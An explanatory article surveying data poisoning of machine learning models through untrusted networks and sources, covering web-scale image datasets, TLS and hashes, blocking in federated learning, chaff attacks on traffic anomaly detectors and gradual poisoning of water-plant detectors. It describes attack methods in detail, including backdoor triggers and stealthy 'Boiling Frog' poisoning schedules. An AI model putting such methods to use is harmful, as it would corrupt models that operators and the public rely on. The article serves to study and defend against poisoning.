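# Data poisoning through untrusted networks and adversarial data sources

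## How training data is collected and what data poisoning is

To build a machine learning model, a developer collects a large set of examples, the training set, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit the examples. Data poisoning means deliberately changing or adding training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that derived signatures of computer worms from network traffic.

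Much training data comes from people the developer has never met, over networks the developer does not run, so a poisoner does not have to break into the developer's computers. The source is the person, device or website where a piece of data originates. The channel is the path the data takes from there, including networks, relays and storage. The collector is the party or program that gathers it into a training set. Filters usually discard unwanted items between collection and training.

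### A photograph and a sensor reading

Suppose a hobbyist posts a photograph of a parrot on a personal website. The page's code contains the address of the picture file and often a short description, called alt-text, that screen readers read aloud to blind visitors. Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived public web pages since 2008, copies the page and publishes the copy in one of its roughly monthly releases.

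*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION, a group that builds open datasets, collected and filtered billions of such pictures. LAION searched Common Crawl's files for images with alt-text, then used about 300 small cloud machines to download the pictures from their original websites. It discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. The filter that removed the most pairs used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and sentences into vectors, lists of numbers that point in similar directions when the picture and sentence match. LAION scored each pair by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) and dropped English pairs below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This removed around 90% of 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion. Because the CLIP filter tests whether the text matches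 the picture, a false picture with a fitting caption passes.

LAION then published a list in which each row holds a picture's web address, text, dimensions and some scores, but not the picture. Anyone who wants to train on LAION-5B must download the pictures again, perhaps years later, and gets whatever those addresses return that day. LAION's filters examined only the copy of the parrot picture that LAION downloaded. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) attributes publishing addresses instead of pictures to storage costs, privacy and copyright.

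A water plant collects data through a more private chain. A sensor in a storage tank measures the water level every few seconds. In a typical plant, the reading travels over a local network, or by radio from a remote site, to a controller that runs the pumps, and a server logs a timestamped copy. Engineers can use that log to train an anomaly detector, a model that learns the pattern of normal operation and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. A script removes blanks and impossible values, such as a level below zero, and the rest becomes training data. Nobody labels this data. The engineers assume that what the plant did on ordinary days was normal.

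Operators often retrain these detectors on fresh readings because a plant's signals drift over time. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during this retraining can make the detector accept the same signals later, during a real attack. The data is harder to reach than in the parrot example, where anyone with a website can put a picture in front of a crawler. To tamper with a tank reading, an attacker needs access to the sensor, the plant's network or the server.

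### How collectors gather data

A web crawler fetches a page, follows its links and fetches more pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a crawl that gathered 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks. No one reads more than a tiny fraction of those pages.

How a dataset is distributed affects when an attacker can poison it. LAION publishes a list of web addresses, and each user fetches the content. Wikipedia and Common Crawl instead publish periodic snapshots, which are copies of the content itself. An attacker can poison a listed address long after the list is published. To poison a snapshot, the attacker must have the false content in place when the copy is made, but it then stays in that copy even if the page is corrected an hour later.

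Other data comes from people who deal with the developer directly. Users contribute chats, ratings, uploads and spam reports. Paid workers label pictures, write example answers or rank a chatbot's answers. The system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists labelling services and paid contractors among its data sources. Such data is small beside a web crawl, but developers use it in the late stages of training that shape how a chatbot responds. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, treat each stage of a language model's training, from the first pass over general text to the final adjustment to human preferences, as a separate point where an attacker can poison the data.

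Sensor logs, like the plant's, accumulate without anyone choosing the individual entries. Developers often use them for continual retraining, in which they keep updating a working model with data it receives in use. Spam filters and malware detectors are also retrained this way. This helps an attacker, who can watch how the current model behaves, submit poisoned data, and try again after the next update.

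A single large model may draw on nearly all of these. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which European Union law requires, reports that the training data for its model Claude Opus 5 includes more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. The sources include Common Crawl, datasets from the sharing platforms GitHub and Hugging Face, Anthropic's own crawler, licensed and private collections, the chats of users who allow it, physical texts, and synthetic data generated by other models. The summary does not give each source's share, so an outsider cannot work out how much of the training set an attacker could reach through a given source. Such omissions are common. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that has found 80 such summaries and is grading them, reports vague and incomplete information and gives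 Anthropic's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

### What does not count as poisoning

Web data is full of mistakes, but most of them do little harm to the models trained on it. Carlini and colleagues note that modern neural networks are resilient to large amounts of random label noise but vulnerable to tiny amounts of adversarial noise. They cite attacks that succeeded with as little as 0.001% of the training examples poisoned. Roughly speaking, random errors pull a model in many directions and largely cancel out, while an attacker chooses examples that all pull it the same way.

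Honest error is harder to separate from poisoning because the difference is intent. A website owner who fills alt-text with search keywords mislabels a picture without meaning to harm a model. If a jammed float makes a tank read half full for a week, the plant's detector may learn the same false pattern that a saboteur would have introduced, and an engineer may be unable to tell from the log which one caused it. Unlike a jammed float, a saboteur can study the engineer's filters and adapt to them.

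Evasion attacks alter the inputs to a finished model and do not affect its training. For example, an attacker might put specially printed stickers on a stop sign so that a car's camera system misreads it. Model poisoning, in which an attacker alters the model's parameters directly, is also distinct from data poisoning, although the resulting behaviour can look the same.

The most common confusion is between training and lookup. Many chatbots search the web or a document store while composing an answer, and the software gives the model the retrieved text along with the user's question. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. A false page can corrupt an answer this way without having been in any training set. Training instead changes the model's parameters. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* explains that the model has no access to the original data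 afterwards.

After a false page is deleted, a lookup system stops retrieving it once its index and stored copies are up to date, but a model trained on the page keeps whatever it learned until its developer retrains or repairs it. The same page can cause harm through both retrieval and training. When a chatbot with web search repeats a falsehood, readers cannot tell from the answer alone whether it came from the search or from training.

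### Availability attacks, targeted attacks and backdoors

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the main types of data poisoning with a toy classifier that labels pictures as dogs or parrots.

An availability attack makes the model worse in general. In the toy case, the attacker swaps labels, marking some dogs as parrots and some parrots as dogs. This shifts the classifier's boundary between the two groups, and errors rise across new pictures of every sort. These attacks are also called indiscriminate or untargeted. They tend to be easy to notice, since a developer who measures accuracy on trustworthy test data will see it fall.

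A targeted attack causes particular errors while the model otherwise works normally. Here the attacker wants the model to label one specific photograph of a dog as a parrot. Accuracy on other pictures stays high, so a routine test won't detect the attack unless it includes that photograph. In another example from the article, a company floods a customer with spam that mentions a rival's name, until the customer's filter learns to treat the name as a sign of spam and discards the rival's genuine offers.

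A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. For example, an attacker adds a yellow sticker to a small share of the training pictures and labels those pictures as parrots. The trained classifier handles ordinary dogs correctly but classifies any dog with a yellow sticker as a parrot. A backdoor takes more work than other poisoning because someone has to supply the trigger after training as well as plant the examples before it.

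The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. If *D* is the clean data and *P* the poison, the rate is |*P*| / (|*D*| + |*P*|), where the bars mean "number of items in". Ten altered pictures in a set of 1,000 give a rate of 1%. For text, the unit should be stated, because counting documents and counting words can give different rates. If ten of 1,000 web pages are poisoned, and the poisoned pages have 100 words each while the rest have 1,000, the attacker controls 1% of the documents but only about 0.1% of the words. Even with the unit fixed, the percentage of data an attacker can modify is not a useful basis for comparing attacks, according to *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), which tested many attacks under common conditions.

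### What the attacker can change, knows and wants

Security researchers specify an attacker before they judge an attack or a defence, since a defence that stops one attacker may not stop another. They first specify what the attacker can control, which may be whole examples, only the labels, or only the content. In a clean-label attack, someone else assigns the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus programs decide how to classify it.

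Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the training data and the model's design and settings, to black-box, where they know almost nothing. Keeping these details secret gives a developer only limited protection, because an attacker can develop the poison on a substitute model. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) report in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, that most black-box poisoning works this way. The attacker collects similar data, trains the substitute on it, crafts poison that works against the substitute and then uses that poison on the real target. Attackers also differ in how specific an error they want. Some need the model to label a dog as a parrot, for example, while others accept any wrong answer.

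Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker with little skill and little money. The attacker can change what a small number of the listed web addresses return, but cannot edit the captions or add addresses, and knows which addresses matter because the list is public. They also assume that everyone who handles the dataset is honest. The water plant's attacker might control one sensor's signal, know little about the detector, and want it to miss a later attack on the pumps. Vassilev and colleagues classify this kind of poisoning as an availability attack, though poisoning that makes a detector miss one attack but still catch every other fault better fits the description of a targeted attack.

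An attacker may also alter data as it travels over the network. This leaves the website itself unchanged, so other visitors may see nothing wrong.

### TLS, hashes and signatures

TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https", protects data on its way between two computers. When a collector's program connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, in which an organisation the program already trusts vouches that a public key belongs to that domain name. The site proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two computers agree on fresh secret keys for the session. They encrypt what they exchange and attach a check value to each chunk, so a relay in between can neither read the parrot photograph nor alter it unnoticed. TLS does not protect against somebody replacing a file on the website beforehand, and a person who buys a lapsed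 domain name can get a valid certificate for it.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a common type, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If LAION had listed a hash beside each address, a trainer could have computed the hash of the downloaded parrot picture and compared the two. Carlini and colleagues found no modern dataset of this kind that included hashes when they wrote. The check also rejects harmless changes, such as a website resizing a picture. It requires a trustworthy copy of the original hash, and it cannot detect a picture that was already false when the collector first saw it.

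A digital signature links a file's hash to a signer. The signer computes the hash and combines it with a private key that they keep secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The signature stays with the file, so a collector can check it years later, whatever relays and disks the file has passed through. A tank sensor with its own key could sign each reading together with the time, and the log server would reject any reading altered on the way. But the sensor would also sign a false level if somebody lifted the float by hand.

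## Alteration of data in transit

The signature on that false tank level would be valid, because a signature protects the integrity and authenticity of a reading but not its truthfulness, and a collector wants all three. Data has integrity if it arrived as the sender sent it, authenticity if it came from the sender it names, and truthfulness if it is correct. If the plant's log server records a level of 3.2 metres, integrity means that the number did not change after it left the sensor. Authenticity means that it came from that sensor and not from a laptop plugged into the plant's network. Truthfulness means that the water stands at 3.2 metres.

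Security writers often treat the correctness of data and its freedom from tampering as one property. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, define integrity as the guarantee that data "are complete and correct and have not been tampered with". Later in the article they separate the two, writing that cryptography can prevent tampering during transmission but that a developer still cannot be sure a dataset from a trusted source is correct.

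Integrity is also of little use without authenticity. An encrypted connection to an impostor delivers the impostor's data perfectly intact.

### Attacks between source and collector

Suppose a dataset lists the parrot photograph at an address that begins with "http" rather than "https". The request and the picture then travel unencrypted through equipment run by several companies. Anyone who runs or has broken into one of those machines can return a different picture. TLS, which "https" addresses use, prevents this. Many websites now redirect old "http" addresses to encrypted ones, but the first request still travels unencrypted, and an attacker can answer it with a false picture instead of passing on the redirect.

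Other attacks send the collector's program to the wrong machine. Before it connects, the program looks up the website's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. An attacker can replace that address with their own machine's, for example by taking over the server that handles the collector's lookups. TLS also stops this if the program checks the certificate, because the attacker's machine cannot prove that it holds the key for the website's domain.

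An attacker can also reroute traffic without changing the address it is sent to. Large networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which numeric addresses they can reach. In BGP hijacking, a network falsely announces somebody else's addresses and can draw their traffic to itself. If the traffic uses TLS, the hijacker can discard it but cannot alter it unnoticed without a valid certificate for the domain. Certificate authorities usually check who controls a domain by contacting it over the internet, so a hijacker who reroutes that check can obtain such a certificate. Authorities now repeat the check from several parts of the network to make this harder.

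TLS does not protect against a dishonest relay that the website itself has chosen. Many sites hire a content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of their files close to visitors. The company typically holds a certificate for the site's name and decrypts the traffic, so it could change a file without breaking any connection's security. A mirror, a separate website that offers a copy of a dataset, has its own name and certificate, so TLS verifies only that the file came from the mirror. In both cases, a collector can detect an altered file by comparing its hash with one obtained directly from the original publisher.

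After the download, TLS no longer protects the data, which may sit on disks or in rented cloud storage for months. The documentation for img2dataset, a popular tool for downloading listed pictures, describes a download of LAION-5B that took ten machines a week and filled 240 terabytes. Somebody with access to the storage could replace a few thousand pictures in a dataset of that size. To detect the replacement, the developer would have to record hashes when the data arrives, keep them where the intruder cannot reach them, and check the data against them before training.

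### How much data travels unprotected

About a tenth of crawler traffic appears to be unencrypted. The best figures for a crawl that feeds training sets come from Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, who counts the protocols used in the January 2025 crawl in *Observations and Measurements of HTTP/2 During Large-Scale Web Crawls*. About 3.50 billion fetches reached a server and recorded a version of HTTP, the protocol for requesting web pages. Of these, 3.12 billion also recorded a version of TLS, which encrypts the connection. The remaining 384 million or so, or 11%, had no encryption. Some of these were probably redirects to encrypted addresses, so the share of stored pages that travelled unencrypted is likely lower.

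Broader statistics are similar. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on data from the delivery network Cloudflare, reports that 98.9% of requests from human visitors are encrypted, compared with 88.3% of those from automated programs, a share that rose about four points in a year. Those programs include search engines and monitoring tools as well as collectors of training data. W3Techs (2026) found that 89.8% of websites sent visitors to an encrypted address by default in April 2026.

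These percentages overstate the protection, because a crawler can use TLS without verifying the server's identity. Scrapy, a widely used crawling toolkit, does not verify certificates by default, according to its documentation page *Security*. Strict checking would exclude many sites worth crawling that have expired or otherwise invalid certificates. Apache Nutch, another open-source crawler, has the same default, and its maintainers closed the report *TrustManager methods do not have certificate validation logic* as "Not A Problem". According to Vaughan, Common Crawl runs a modified version of Nutch, which may or may not keep that default. Without certificate checks, a false address record or a hijacked route works almost as well against an "https" address as against an "http" one, because the crawler will set up an encrypted session with any server that answers.

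Few collectors check hashes either. By default, img2dataset computes a SHA-256 hash of every picture but does not check it against anything. Users can supply the expected hashes and have the tool drop pictures that do not match. The default matters because img2dataset accounted for about three quarters of the requests that Carlini and colleagues logged on domains they had bought. After they reported the problem to dataset maintainers, six of the datasets they studied began to publish SHA-256 hashes. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

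Collectors have a reason to skip the hash check, since it rejects any picture that has changed, even if a website only resized it. Carlini and colleagues returned to the addresses in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 list of 3.3 million captioned pictures, and found 2.9 million pictures still online. Only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million.

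Datasets downloaded as finished files are not much better protected. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, write that publishers rarely offer more than an MD5 hash on a website. An attacker can prepare two different files with the same MD5 hash. Even a secure hash offers little protection if it is stored beside the file, because an intruder who replaces one can replace the other.

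### Evidence of real attacks

The opportunity exists, but there is little direct evidence that anyone has used it against training data. Stokes and colleagues list alteration during transmission among the ways to poison a dataset, but give no case of it. Carlini and colleagues excluded interference with unencrypted requests from their study, and they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset by any method. There is better evidence of network attacks on other systems. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) cites research on hijacked routes in the Bitcoin network and a news report that attacks on US energy companies involved a compromised core router.

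The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that attacks have not happened. If a relay swaps a picture for one collector, the website and every other visitor still have the original, and a collector without a hash has nothing to check the picture against. However, attackers have easier options, such as controlling a listed website, which lets them reach everyone who later downloads from it rather than only those whose traffic passes through a particular router.

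An attacker on the network can also block data instead of changing it, which may be even harder to notice. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, another dataset of image URLs and captions. In its smallest version, only 9.8 million of the 12.8 million listed images were still accessible. When almost a quarter of a download fails for ordinary reasons, a few thousand more failures would not stand out.

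### Blocking messages in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one model together without handing over their raw data. A server sends the current model to a random selection of devices, or clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, a list of changes to the parameters. The server adds the average update, scaled by a step size, to the model and starts another round:

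new model = old model + step size × (sum of the updates received / number of updates)

A client whose update never arrives does not affect that average. If only a few clients hold examples of some category, an attacker who blocks those clients can prevent the model from learning it. The result resembles that of a targeted attack, though this is not strictly data poisoning because nobody changes or adds training data. Severi and colleagues suggest that a government could use the method to censor a word-prediction model, especially for a minority language whose speakers live in one region. They mention jamming wireless signals, hijacking routes and breaking into routers as ways to block the traffic.

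The attacker first has to find out which clients matter. With encrypted traffic they can see who takes part in each round but cannot read the updates. They can, however, join as an ordinary client and so receive the shared model every round. Severi and colleagues have the attacker test each new model on some examples of the target category and calculate

improvement = loss of the previous model − loss of the new model

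where loss is a measure of error. The attacker credits the improvement to every client that took part in the round. After many rounds, clients that really hold the category tend to have higher average scores than those that were merely present at the right time. The attacker then blocks the highest scorers whenever the server selects them.

The experiments simulated this with three standard datasets: handwritten digits (EMNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and short encyclopedia texts (DBPedia). There were 100 clients for the digits and 60 for the others, and the server selected ten per round. In the runs below, 15 clients held the target category, which made up at least half of each one's data. The attacker watched encrypted traffic for 30 rounds before blocking any clients. The table gives the final accuracy on the target category, averaged over four runs.

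| Dataset | No blocking | 5 random clients blocked | 5 chosen clients blocked | 15 random clients blocked | 15 chosen clients blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 80% | 82% | 78% | 82% | 71% |
| FashionMNIST | 55% | 53% | 38% | 50% | 1% |
| DBPedia | 53% | 54% | 6% | 45% | 0% |

Random blocking did little, so most of the damage came from choosing the right clients. The attack was weak on EMNIST because the attacker identified these clients poorly, finding on average only 7 of the 15 even after 70 rounds, compared with almost 12 on DBPedia. Identification is hard under encryption because a quarter of the clients hold the target category, so the attacker rarely sees a round of ten clients that includes none of them. Accuracy over all categories fell by only about 1% on average in the encrypted runs, so a server that monitored overall accuracy would probably miss the attack.

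Severi and colleagues lead with a result in which an attacker who could read the clients' updates blocked five clients and cut accuracy on another DBPedia category from 87% to 17%. When the updates were encrypted, accuracy fell to 22%, so encryption preserved only five percentage points. On FashionMNIST, an attacker who could observe only 20 of the 60 clients still reduced accuracy on the target category by about 44% of its original value.

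Blocking does more damage when combined with poisoning. When five malicious clients also sent the server harmful updates, accuracy on the same DBPedia category fell to zero. Clipping, a standard defence that limits the size of each update, did not help by itself.

In the proposed defence, the server scores clients the same way the attacker does and doubles the chance of selecting the most useful ones. The server normally has the advantage because it has access to individual updates, while the attacker can observe only their combined effect. Against blocking under encryption, the defence raised accuracy on the DBPedia category from 22% to 97%, above the 87% the model reached without an attack. Against blocking and poisoning together, accuracy reached 95% when the defence was combined with clipping. But the server needs its own examples of the category under attack, so its operator has to know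 in advance which categories to protect.

It is uncertain how well these numbers carry over to real systems. Companies run federated learning on far more than 100 devices, and so many of them may hold data on a category that blocking a handful changes nothing. A case closer to the experiment would be speakers of a minority language who share one internet provider. Severi and colleagues did not test delay. In a system that closes each round at a deadline, a late update has the same effect as a lost one. If the system accepts late updates, the server would receive changes calculated for an older model, and the harm would depend on how much weight it gives them.

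### Does a secured channel make the data safe?

Stokes and colleagues write that if cryptographic hashes authenticate the datasets, software and model, "the system's integrity is assured". In the narrow sense of integrity this is reasonable. It is easy, though, to slide from there to the belief that data from a secured channel is safe to train on. That conclusion needs several premises:

1. The data arrived as it was sent.
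2. It came from whoever holds the name on the certificate.
3. The holder of that name is the party the collector decided to trust.
4. That party controls what its own equipment sends.
5. What it sends is correct.

TLS with certificate checking supports the first two and stops attackers who can alter the data only through the network. The collector has to establish the rest another way.

Even all five together are not quite enough. In the federated learning experiments, the model failed because some updates were missing, even though those that reached the server could all be intact, authentic and based on correct data. A collector therefore also needs some reason to think the data is complete.

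Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains that image datasets still listed and obtained valid certificates for them from Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority. Let's Encrypt issued the certificates properly, since certificates of this kind confirm who controls a domain now. The datasets' makers had relied on whoever controlled the domains when they compiled the lists, and a valid certificate did not show that a domain still belonged to the same party.

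If an intruder takes over an honest website's server, the domain name still belongs to its rightful owner, but the intruder controls what the server sends. For this reason, Scrapy's developers advise users to treat every response as untrusted, even from a site they trust. Signing the files helps only if the intruder cannot get the signing key. Stokes and colleagues state that their system of signed dataset records assumes secure computers and software.

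Securing data in transit does not stop a labeller from lying. A worker can log in with the right password, mark a dog as a parrot and send the label over an encrypted connection, so that a false label arrives authentic and unaltered. Berghoff and colleagues recommend checking how reliable labellers are and reviewing random samples of their work. A sample can expose a worker who lies often, but it will probably miss one who mislabels a few chosen pictures. Honest mistakes make such lies harder to spot. According to research that Berghoff and colleagues cite, these mistakes can affect as many as 30% of the labels in a dataset.

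An intruder who lifts the float falsifies the level without breaking into a computer, and everyone who handles the reading afterwards passes it on honestly. Berghoff and colleagues treat control over the environment that data comes from as a fundamental question for anyone who collects it. A plant may fully control its network but protect a remote tank with only a simple fence. To detect the false level, an engineer would have to compare it with something the intruder did not also change, such as a second sensor or the flow through the pumps.

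## Poisoned sensor readings and network traffic

Comparing a tank's level with the flow through the pumps won't expose an attacker who changes what the sensors measure instead of what they report. For example, anyone who can send traffic across a network can change the traffic counts that a detector learns from, and every count will still be correct.

Like the water plant's anomaly detector, such a system treats recent measurements as normal, so anyone who supplies some of them helps set what it counts as normal.

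### A detector for network traffic

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a PCA-based anomaly detector using data from Abilene, the backbone of a US research network. The data included 54 traffic volumes every five minutes, one for each direction of the 15 links between Abilene's 12 sites and one for each line into or out of a site. The detector is meant to spot denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. A flood is hard to see on any single backbone link because the link carries so much other traffic.

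The 54 volumes do not vary independently, since a flow from one site to another usually crosses several links and adds to all of them at once. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses this. It treats each five-minute measurement as a point in a space with 54 dimensions, subtracts the average, and finds the direction in which the points vary most:

first component = the direction *w*, of length 1, that maximises the sum over all times *t* of (*y*(*t*) · *w*)²

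where *y*(*t*) is the measurement at time *t* minus the average. The next component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. On Abilene, four components captured most of the variation. The detector splits each new measurement into a part that lies along those four directions and a remainder, the residual. It raises an alarm when the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold.

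### How extra traffic turns the components

Suppose a network has only two links, A and B, and the detector keeps one component. In a normal week, traffic on link A swings 10 units above and below its average. Traffic on link B swings 2 units in step with it. The component points along (10, 2), close to link A's axis. If the swings are *a* and *b*, a flood of size *d* on link B leaves a residual of

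*d* × *a* / √(*a*² + *b*²)

A flood of 20 units therefore leaves a residual of 19.6, and a detector that sounds the alarm at 10 catches it.

During the week before the flood, the attacker sends extra traffic over link B, adding more when the network is busy, until the swing on that link reaches 30 units. PCA finds the direction of greatest variation, so after retraining the component points along (10, 30). The same flood now lies mostly along the component and leaves a residual of only 6.3. If the threshold has not changed, the detector does not flag the flood.

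The extra traffic, which researchers call chaff, has to vary. A constant stream would only raise link B's average, which PCA subtracts.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested two kinds of chaff on the real data. An attacker who knows nothing about current traffic adds a fixed amount at random times. One who can see the volume on the link where the chaff enters adds more when that link is busier than usual. The second method did more damage. The detector missed 4% of attacks without poisoning, twice as many when the better-informed attacker raised average traffic on the links along the target flow by 4%, and 24% when the increase was 10%. They also found that keeping more components did not protect the detector.

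The poisoning rate is a poor guide to this attack. The fraction of poisoned examples could be very high, because chaff may affect much of the week's data, but the chaff changes each measurement only slightly, and only on the links along one flow.

### Gradual poisoning

Operators often retrain the traffic detector weekly. They leave out measurements that set off an alarm, so a sudden burst of chaff may never reach the training set. A patient attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week, because a detector trained on the previous week's chaff accepts slightly more. Rubinstein and colleagues call this the Boiling Frog attack. When the chaff grew by 5% each week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks.

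Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The two faster schedules greatly increased the share of missed attacks within a few weeks. The two slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were stealthier. According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, spreading the attack out this way significantly reduces the volume of chaff and lengthens the campaign only moderately.

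The arithmetic is easier to follow for a simpler detector, which stores the average of *n* past readings and raises an alarm at anything further than *R* from it. An attacker submits a reading just inside that limit. Retraining moves the average by *R*/(*n* + 1), and the next false reading can go that much further. If the detector never discards data, each poisoned reading moves the average less than the one before, and shifting it by a distance *D* takes about

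*n* × (e^(*D*/*R*) − 1)

poisoned readings. That is 1.7 times the original data for a shift of *R*, and 19 times for a shift of 3*R*. If the detector instead drops its oldest reading whenever it adds a new one, about *n* × *D*/*R* readings are enough, or three times the original data for a shift of 3*R*. Discarding old data helps a detector keep up with honest change, but it also makes the attacker's work much cheaper.

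An attacker who supplies only part of the data makes slower progress than these formulas predict, because genuine readings pull the average back. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds on the attack for this kind of detector, including for attackers with limited control over the traffic.

### When every measurement is true

In *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), the attacker can add junk traffic, called chaff, but cannot submit false traffic reports or delay or discard other people's traffic. False reports would be riskier than chaff because they might contradict the counts from neighbouring sites and expose the compromised router. The chaff really does cross the network, so every measurement in the training set is accurate. The data is also authentic, unaltered and complete.

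The training set was still poisoned, because data poisoning requires a deliberate change to the training data but not a false record. The mistake was to assume that the poisoned week was typical. Its unstated label, "normal", was arguably not false, since the chaff harmed nobody by itself and an engineer who reviewed that week would have been right to say that no flood had taken place.

A customer who starts making large nightly backups could accidentally turn the components in the same way, which would differ from the attack only in intent, as with the jammed float. Rubinstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which routing outages distorted this detector's model of normal traffic.

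In a water plant, the equivalent would be an intruder who opens a valve every night to lower the water level in a tank. A second level sensor would confirm the reading, because the reading is correct. Accuracy checks cannot stop this kind of poisoning, so a defence has to limit how much unusual data can change the model, whether or not the data is accurate.

### The ANTIDOTE defence

ANTIDOTE does this by having PCA maximise the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a few extreme points can greatly influence it. The MAD is the median distance from the median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the variance is 2 and the MAD is 1. If somebody changes the 5 to 100, the variance rises to 1,522 but the MAD is still 1.

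ANTIDOTE uses an existing algorithm, PCA-GRID, to find the directions with the largest median absolute deviation. It also replaces the alarm threshold. The original threshold assumes that residuals follow a bell curve, but the real residuals included more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore based the new threshold on a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values. According to Nelson, the old threshold would have misclassified too much normal traffic if used with the new components.

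On clean data, the two detectors performed about equally well. Under moderate amounts of chaff, the original detector's performance began to approach random guessing, while ANTIDOTE missed fewer attacks, rejected more of the contaminated training data and protected nearly every flow through the network. In Nelson's comparison with 10% chaff, the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms worsened only slightly for ANTIDOTE but greatly for the original detector.

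Nelson also found that, even before poisoning, the original detector was weak against floods between Chicago and Los Angeles. Its components lay close to the flows on that route, so a flood there left little residual. PCA-GRID's components did not have this weakness.

An attacker who can shift more than half of the points can move the median as far as they like. A method that ignores unusual traffic will also be slow to learn from legitimate changes that affect only part of the week, such as those nightly backups.

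### Classifiers trained on network flows

Other security systems learn from labelled records of connections, called flows, and sort new ones into classes such as malicious and harmless. Severi and others (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, planted backdoors in such systems with a clean-label attack. They used techniques for explaining a model's decisions to find the features that most influenced them, and built the trigger from those features. The attack worked at very low poisoning rates. They also used a statistical model of traffic to generate less conspicuous triggers. The chaff attack on Abilene needs no trigger, because the distorted components hide an ordinary flood.

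### False signals in a water plant

Attackers face a different problem with industrial detectors, because physical laws relate the sensor readings to one another. If a tank's level rises while the flow into it has stopped, something is wrong.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested whether an attacker could poison a detector gradually. It used data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The data cover 51 signals, recorded every second during seven days of normal running and four days that included 36 staged attacks. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short stretch of readings and then tries to reconstruct it. A network trained on normal data reconstructs unfamiliar readings badly, and a large enough error sets off the alarm.

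The attacker controlled one sensor and wanted to report, for example, a low level in a full tank so that the pumps would overfill it. They knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain. But the detector retrained only on readings that had not set off an alarm, so each poisoned reading had to pass as normal. The poisoned detector also had to avoid raising alarms on clean data, or the engineers would notice.

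Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two algorithms for poisoning a detector's training data. Interpolation moves the false signal from normal towards the planned attack in the largest steps that avoid an alarm. Back-gradient optimisation works backwards through training to estimate how a change in the poison would affect the detector's error on the planned attack.

Neither algorithm could hide any of the ten tested SWaT attacks at full strength. When the attacks were weakened, four went undetected, but one of those was too small to set off the alarm even without poisoning. Adding two related sensors to the model blocked the other three.

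The detector was hard to poison partly because the attacks were extreme. In one, the level reading rose to 1.8 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1. Kravchik and Shabtai also point to the physical links between signals, and to the network's small size, which left few ways to change its response to the attack without spoiling its response to normal data. The detector's input windows overlapped, so one altered reading appeared in several of them and had to look plausible in each. On artificial signals, the amount of poison needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set. The largest attacks that succeeded on one of these signals required more poison than there was training data.

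A year later, the same researchers and a third author reported nearly the opposite in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021). They tried seven of the ten attacks, all on water-level sensors. Interpolation hid six of them at every window length tested, using 1 to 39 poisoned sequences. It hid the seventh, a slow false fall in a tank's level, only with the shortest window. Back-gradient optimisation, the more sophisticated method, did worse.

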